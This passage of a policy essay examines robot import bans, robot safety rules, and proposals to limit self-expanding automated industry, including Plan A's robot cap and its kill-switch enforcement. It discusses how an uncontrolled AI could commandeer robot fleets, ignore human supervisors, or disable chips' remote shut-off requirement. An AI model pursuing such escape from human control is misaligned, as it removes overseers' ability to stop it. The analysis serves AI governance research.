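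American robot makers could also face higher costs. Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots poses challenges for US firms* reports that many of them use Chinese components or do some assembly abroad. The head of one robot investment company called the resulting problems "almost impossible to solve for in the short term". According to Infobae, the research firm IDC projects that the ban could leave American companies' 2030 revenue from deploying humanoids 58% below its earlier estimate. The predicted decline is more believable than its exact size because the humanoid market barely exists yet.

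A price rise matters most where robots are barely worth buying. A $65,000 humanoid that saves $60,000 a year pays for itself in 13 months. If import limits raised its price by 30%, payback would take 17 months, which most factories could probably accept. If the same robot worked at half human speed and saved only $20,000 a year, the price rise would lengthen payback from 39 months to 51, and the robot might wear out before then.

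Tariffs on all machinery could cost factories much more than the robot ban does. Suppose an automated production line contains $100,000 of mobile robots and $900,000 of other imported equipment. A 25% tariff would add $25,000 to the cost if it applied only to the robots, and $250,000 if it applied to everything.

The best argument for the limits is that an industry can't make its products cheaply until it has customers. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that no American company will invest in an inexpensive, open humanoid while competing with subsidised Chinese ones. It also argues that acting now costs far less than replacing millions of foreign robots later. That last point is convincing for humanoids, because American factories have hardly begun to use them.

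Whether protected companies would catch up depends on how fast they learn. If an American humanoid costs twice as much as a Chinese one, and costs halve with every three doublings of cumulative production, American makers would have to increase their cumulative production eightfold to match today's Chinese price. By then Chinese robots would probably be cheaper still, because Chinese makers also have foreign customers to learn from. Protection could still be worthwhile for security, but the government might have to keep it for many years.

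There are a few early signs of new capacity. Infobae reports that one distributor stopped importing Chinese humanoids and opened its own factory in the United States. Evan Beard, whose company Standard Bots makes robot arms there, told Semafor that he took calls from potential customers late into the night of the ban. Beard is not a neutral source, since he also wants the government to restrict foreign arms, which compete with his own.

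The ban would probably do less harm if it treated allies differently. Erik Nieves, who runs Plus One Robotics, objected that it also affected Japan, Germany and South Korea, and warned that American companies could become complacent without competition from those countries. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the ban but concedes that the 65% test may be very hard to meet at first. It wants the Department of War to approve robots assembled in the United States from allied parts if the companies that assemble them have a credible plan to switch to American parts. That would still push companies to drop Chinese suppliers, but they wouldn't have to wait for an American gearbox industry to develop.

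So far, the evidence consists mostly of expert opinion about higher costs and promises of new capacity. Comparing robot prices in the United States and abroad, and counting how many of the promised factories are producing by the end of 2027, would resolve much of the uncertainty about both.

### Self-sustaining AI as a policy aim

Nobody appears to have designed any of these measures with self-sustaining AI production in mind. American officials give hacking, interrupted supplies and weapons production as their reasons. Where AI is a factor, they want more AI hardware. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026) reports that one stated goal of the July listings was to protect the American AI build-out from Chinese threats. China presents its mineral controls as a matter of security and its August measures as retaliation.

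The FCC's rule depends on where a robot comes from and whether it can move around, not on whether it makes other robots or how many people its factory still needs. A company could run an entire chip plant with American-made robots and no human workers without breaking the rule. Fixed arms and machine tools, which would probably do much of the work in such a plant, aren't on the list.

These policies could make self-sustaining production easier. Each government wants more of the robot supply chain at home, and if they succeed, several countries will each have more of the industries that AI would need. An AI system could then depend on workers and suppliers in one country instead of a dozen, which would leave fewer places where people could cut it off.

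The approval process may unintentionally help researchers measure how close the robot industry is to closure. Applicants have to tell the Department of War where every part comes from and which suppliers they can't replace. Researchers would need much the same information, and could use these records if the department let them see them.

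## Safety rules for robots and limits on self-expanding production

Import bans and subsidies depend on where a robot comes from. Governments could also regulate what a robot is able to do, as they do with cars, or limit how fast automated industry expands. They already have many rules on what robots can do, but limits on expansion are still proposals. The most detailed proposal comes from people whose main concern is superintelligence.

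### One software update away

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, warns that a single software update could make millions of robots serve a hostile government or an AI system that nobody controls. The FCC's ban reflects a similar fear about foreign robots, but the paper's warning applies to robots from any country. The danger grows with a robot's abilities, and Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable AI model.

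The proposed remedies form a pyramid. The base is safe design, which includes software that copes with malfunctions and human monitoring at crucial points in hazardous work. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, such as manufacturer liability, mandatory standards and outright bans on the riskiest combinations of features.

A robot should also have only the abilities its job requires, a principle borrowed from computer security. Designers would leave out any sensors, strength or computing power that the task doesn't need, and regulators would ask manufacturers to justify each addition. The rules would vary with the setting. A robot that cleans floors would need few restrictions in an ordinary home and more around vulnerable people, and it would not be allowed in a military command centre.

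This preference for specialised robots could make self-sufficient AI harder to achieve, although Vermeer and colleagues don't argue for it on those grounds. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the rare and awkward jobs in the AI hardware chain, so discouraging them would leave more of those jobs to people. But factory arms, excavators and cranes do much of the work in Binder's automated economy, so specialisation alone wouldn't stop it from expanding.

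The paper also lists sample rules, one of which would keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) out of the software that controls mobile robots and use narrower AI instead. This rule already fits the technology poorly, because the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra beat the best specialised one in Nvidia's simulated tests. If regulators counted models like Astra as AGI, manufacturers might have to sell worse robots. The rule would still allow a general model to help create the narrower one under human supervision, which might recover some of the lost performance.

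Another sample rule would allow software updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station. That would make it harder for an outsider to send malicious software over the air, but it wouldn't stop a compromised update from the manufacturer. Humanoids must recharge every few hours, so a bad update could still reach a whole fleet within a day. Sending each update to a few robots first would probably help more, and it would cost little.

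Vermeer and colleagues concede that few restrictions, if any, would reduce the risk in every setting without an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. Bans are also hard to enforce, because companies can meet the exact wording of a definition while evading its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines. Vermeer and colleagues still urge governments to create dedicated regulators now, modeled loosely on American aviation agencies, because designs are cheaper to change before robots become common.

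### Gaps in American, European and British rules

Perlo and colleagues reviewed the rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain as they stood in 2025. The strongest dealt with physical injury and data misuse, mostly through laws on vehicles, drones, machinery and privacy. They found very little on job losses or the power that robots could give their owners.

Self-driving cars have some of the clearest rules. A 2024 British law makes an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while the car drives itself. German law instead holds a car's "keeper", roughly its owner, strictly liable for injuries if the car needs almost no human input. Perlo and colleagues think this rule overlooks the manufacturer and whoever last updated the software. Liability could be harder to assign for factory humanoids, since one company may build the body,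 another supply the AI model and a third give the instructions. In the United States, it isn't clear which agency would oversee robots other than vehicles and drones.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, covers a much wider range of robots, including ones whose behaviour changes as they learn. It bars a machine from acting outside its "defined task and movement space". Inspectors can easily check this for a robot arm in a cage, but a general-purpose robot is valuable because it can do unfamiliar tasks. A narrow definition of its task would remove much of that value, and a very broad one would leave the rule with little effect.

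The EU's AI Act also applies to some of these machines, and in 2025 the two laws overlapped in confusing ways. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on a machine's safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. A company that keeps the data for a year satisfies both, although Perlo and colleagues call the requirements contradictory. The Machinery Regulation's rule that people must always be able to correct a machine is a more serious problem, because it doesn't make clear whether this means steering a robot while it works or sending it new software, or who should be responsible.

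Perlo and colleagues want governments to require a safety certificate before anyone uses such robots in public. Each robot would come with a "model card" describing its training, intended settings and safety test results, and governments could restrict it to the intended settings. Perlo and colleagues also recommend recorders like the black boxes in aircraft. Certification would take time to set up because there are still few reliable safety tests for robots that learn and act on their own.

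Product rules can't settle whether the law should let AI-controlled robots build other robots, because they apply to one machine at a time. Every robot in a factory could be certified, stick to its defined task and have a legally responsible owner while the factory as a whole built more factories.

### What a head start would be worth

Rapid industrial growth could shift power between countries. In his August essay, Binder argues that a fully automated country wouldn't need workers to make weapons and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with automated industry could therefore have far more firepower than a populous one without it. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival.

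If two countries start at the same size and grow at the same rate, but one starts *L* years earlier, it will be 2^(*L*/*T*) times as large as the other, where *T* is the doubling time in years.

| Doubling time | Leader's relative size after a two-year head start |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 20 months | 2.3 times |
| 4 years | 1.4 times |

The last two rows match Binder's estimates for an economy that reinvests half its output and for the first doubling of electricity generation. The advantage might therefore be modest at first, giving rivals some time to respond. Starting size also matters, since a country with a quarter of its rival's industry would need a two-year head start at the fastest of these rates to catch up.

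In a Forethought podcast, Tom Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments have a structural advantage. A country with such a government might lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance, possibly because its government could more easily hold down consumption and override local objections to mines and power lines. At Binder's rates for emergency running, an economy would grow to 32 times its original size in six years without consumption, but to less than seven times with it.

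Democracies can also hold down consumption when voters feel threatened, as the United States did in the Second World War. An authoritarian advantage is therefore more plausible if the expansion begins in peacetime and nobody treats it as an emergency.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Automation could also change how governments treat their own people. Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this has helped keep governments accountable. He compares a fully automated country to one that lives on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore the public. Norway is an exception because it became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This is a reason to put safeguards in place before automation makes citizens less necessary.

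One approach is to share the proceeds. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed taxes on automated labour and a public wealth fund, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Sharing doesn't have to stop growth. In Binder's 20-month case, half of all output goes to consumption, and the amount available to consumers also doubles every 20 months.

Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* discusses the worry that income payments would last only as long as the government chose to continue them. It describes an extreme alternative in which citizens own particular machines and buildings and have a device to direct them, shut them down or even destroy them. Epoch AI concedes that this could sound cartoonish and would be extremely risky if done badly. Hackers could also target the millions of shut-off devices. Still, people who could switch off the machines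 would have much more bargaining power than people who only received payments.

### Counting workers, licensing plants and keeping people involved

Other measures would aim at the expansion itself, or at AI's dependence on people. The mildest is to track both. Cotra's proposed count of essential workers would do part of this, and Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the United States track how robots and advanced AI are being combined. A count wouldn't restrain anyone by itself, but a government could decide in advance to start inspecting automated plants if, for example, the number of workers AI needed fell below a million.

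Governments could also require companies to report fully automated plants or get licenses for them, but it would be hard to decide which plants to include. A rule that covered only plants with no staff would include an automated bakery, which brings self-sustaining AI no closer, and leave out a plant with 100 supervisors, even if it made thousands of robots or machine tools. Companies could also evade the rule easily by hiring one person. A sensible definition would depend on what the plant makes and how much human work goes into each unit.

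Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits don't justify the extreme risks. This proposal is much narrower than licensing the factories that make robots or chips, but it is one of the few that covers a whole production process.

A government might also require people to stay involved in certain steps. Vermeer and colleagues want human monitoring of hazardous work, and Perlo and colleagues say governments could ban robots from situations where no person could intervene. These proposals could prevent accidents, but they wouldn't keep AI dependent on people. If a plant can run without its human supervisor, an AI system in control of it can ignore the supervisor.

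AI would stay dependent on people only if they did necessary work that machines couldn't do. For example, if a rule stopped anyone from building robots that could service lithography machines, chip production would eventually stop without human technicians. Relying on technicians would also limit how fast chip production could grow, which would give companies a strong reason to evade the rule. The rule would have to cover every country with lithography machines, because a robot developed in one could soon be used in all of them.

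### Plan A's cap on robots

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, released a scenario that includes an international cap on robots. Daniel Kokotajlo is one of the scenario's six authors, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* describes the scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

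Most of Plan A concerns AI research and chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that chip factories are relatively easy to regulate because there are few of them and large companies own them. Robots would be much harder to regulate, because China alone has more than 150 companies making humanoids, and many other firms make robotic arms and vehicles.

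*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, quotes the terms of the robot cap. Countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and monitor it much as they monitor data centres. Production of robots and computing hardware could grow no more than fourfold a year, and the United States would be capped at 80 million robots in 2032. Companies would need a permit, priced at around $200,000, for each robot.

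The reviewer expects permits to cost more than that, and Binder's figures support this. His $30,000 robot does about $260,000 of work a year, so even with a $200,000 permit it would pay for itself in under 11 months. If the government sold all 80 million permits at that price in one year, it would raise $16 trillion, roughly enough to pay every American the $45,000 dividend that Plan A describes for 2032.

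The cap is also very loose. Fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months. 80 million robots is more than twice the 30 million workers in the earlier illustration of how many people AI production needs. If the robots were good enough, the American allowance alone could cover all that work. The cap would slow the most extreme expansion, but it wouldn't prevent self-sufficient AI.

Plan A also limits growth of the whole economy. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the countries in the scenario cap growth at about one doubling a year because they fear faster growth would be destabilising. He adds that this cap isn't one of the plan's core principles. One doubling a year is close to the fastest rate Binder calculates for present production methods, so the cap would matter mainly if those methods improved.

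The reviewer considers the robot cap the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Allocating permits by population would give China about four times as many as the United States, while allocating them by the number of industrial robots installed in 2025 would give it about nine times as many. China would have reason to object to the first rule because it would shrink China's lead, and the United States would have reason to object to the second because it would preserve that lead. Countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two, and isn't sure that an international cap is worth pursuing.

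Such disagreements could be dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives governments no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying each other's data centres. Smaller disputes, such as whether an automated crane needs a permit, would call for a less drastic remedy.

### Enforcing the cap

Plan A would give each country ways to disable the other's new hardware. American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Even a fully automated industry would depend on these messages, an artificial version of the NASA team's "vitamin parts", unless it could disable this requirement or make chips without it.

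If one side broke the agreement, the other would destroy its data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson argues that the other side would also have to destroy the fabs and robots, because billions of robots could quickly build new fabs, which could supply new data centres. Plan A therefore puts the fabs and robots in zones that the other side could easily attack. Davidson points out that these zones would by then contain most of the physical economy.

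Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. A country that did would expect to lose its own fabs and robots in return, and the companies that owned them would lobby hard against it. He notes that Nvidia persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, though far less money was at stake then. If he is right, the threat becomes less believable each time industry doubles in size.

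Davidson leans towards halting the construction of fabs and computing hardware first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments then wouldn't have to destroy a huge stock of hardware they had allowed to build up. The main purpose is to keep the pause in AI stable, but a limit on chips would also limit the number of AI-controlled robots. However, software is easier to steal than hardware, and he thinks AI that improves mainly through software might be harder to make safe.

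A treaty that only prevented superintelligence might leave industry free to expand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty that would delay superintelligence until countries could develop it safely. But Binder's growth rates assume AI that can do human work, not superintelligence. To prevent an industrial explosion, a treaty would have to stop AI short of human ability or limit the machines as well. In Plan A, for example, AI is halted at the level of top human experts, but the economy still nearly doubles each year.

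### Would production simply move elsewhere?

Binder thinks any attempt to prevent the expansion would be very hard to sustain. If one American state bans the robots, investors can build in another. If the United States bans them, China can build a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. Any country that allowed them would be far richer within a few years, so countries would always be tempted to do so.

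This is convincing as an argument against a ban by one country. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate AI at home first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese AI progress relies heavily on American progress. That reasoning doesn't apply to robots, because China already has the larger robot industry and so could continue without American help.

Binder's argument is weaker against a group of countries that control essential supplies. Anyone building an automated economy today would need lithography machines from the Netherlands, and probably precision gears from Japan and magnets from China. Those suppliers could refuse to sell. Binder says an automated economy wouldn't need anything from the rest of the world, but that would be true only after it achieved closure. An embargo would have to start while the new industry still depended on imports.

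Large-scale expansion would also be hard to hide, since it would require new mines, factories and power stations. If the first doubling took about four years, other governments would probably notice well before it was complete. That would give them time to cut off supplies or negotiate, though noticing alone wouldn't stop the expansion.

The temptation to break an agreement also depends on how much growth the agreement allows. A country that cheated on a complete ban could become vastly richer than the rest, whereas Plan A would still let countries that complied grow faster than any economy in history. The reviewer of Plan A asks whether coming third would be a disaster or would merely mean being billionaires while the winners were trillionaires. Many governments might accept being less rich than the winners, but military rivals might not, because a fourfold advantage in weapons could be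 decisive even between two very rich countries.

The closest precedent is nuclear arms control. The reviewer doesn't think the arguments against an AI agreement are clearly stronger than those against limiting nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, but finds it worrying that a nuclear deal took so long. Delay would be much more harmful with AI, because if industry were already doubling every year, it would grow 32-fold during five years of talks. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%.
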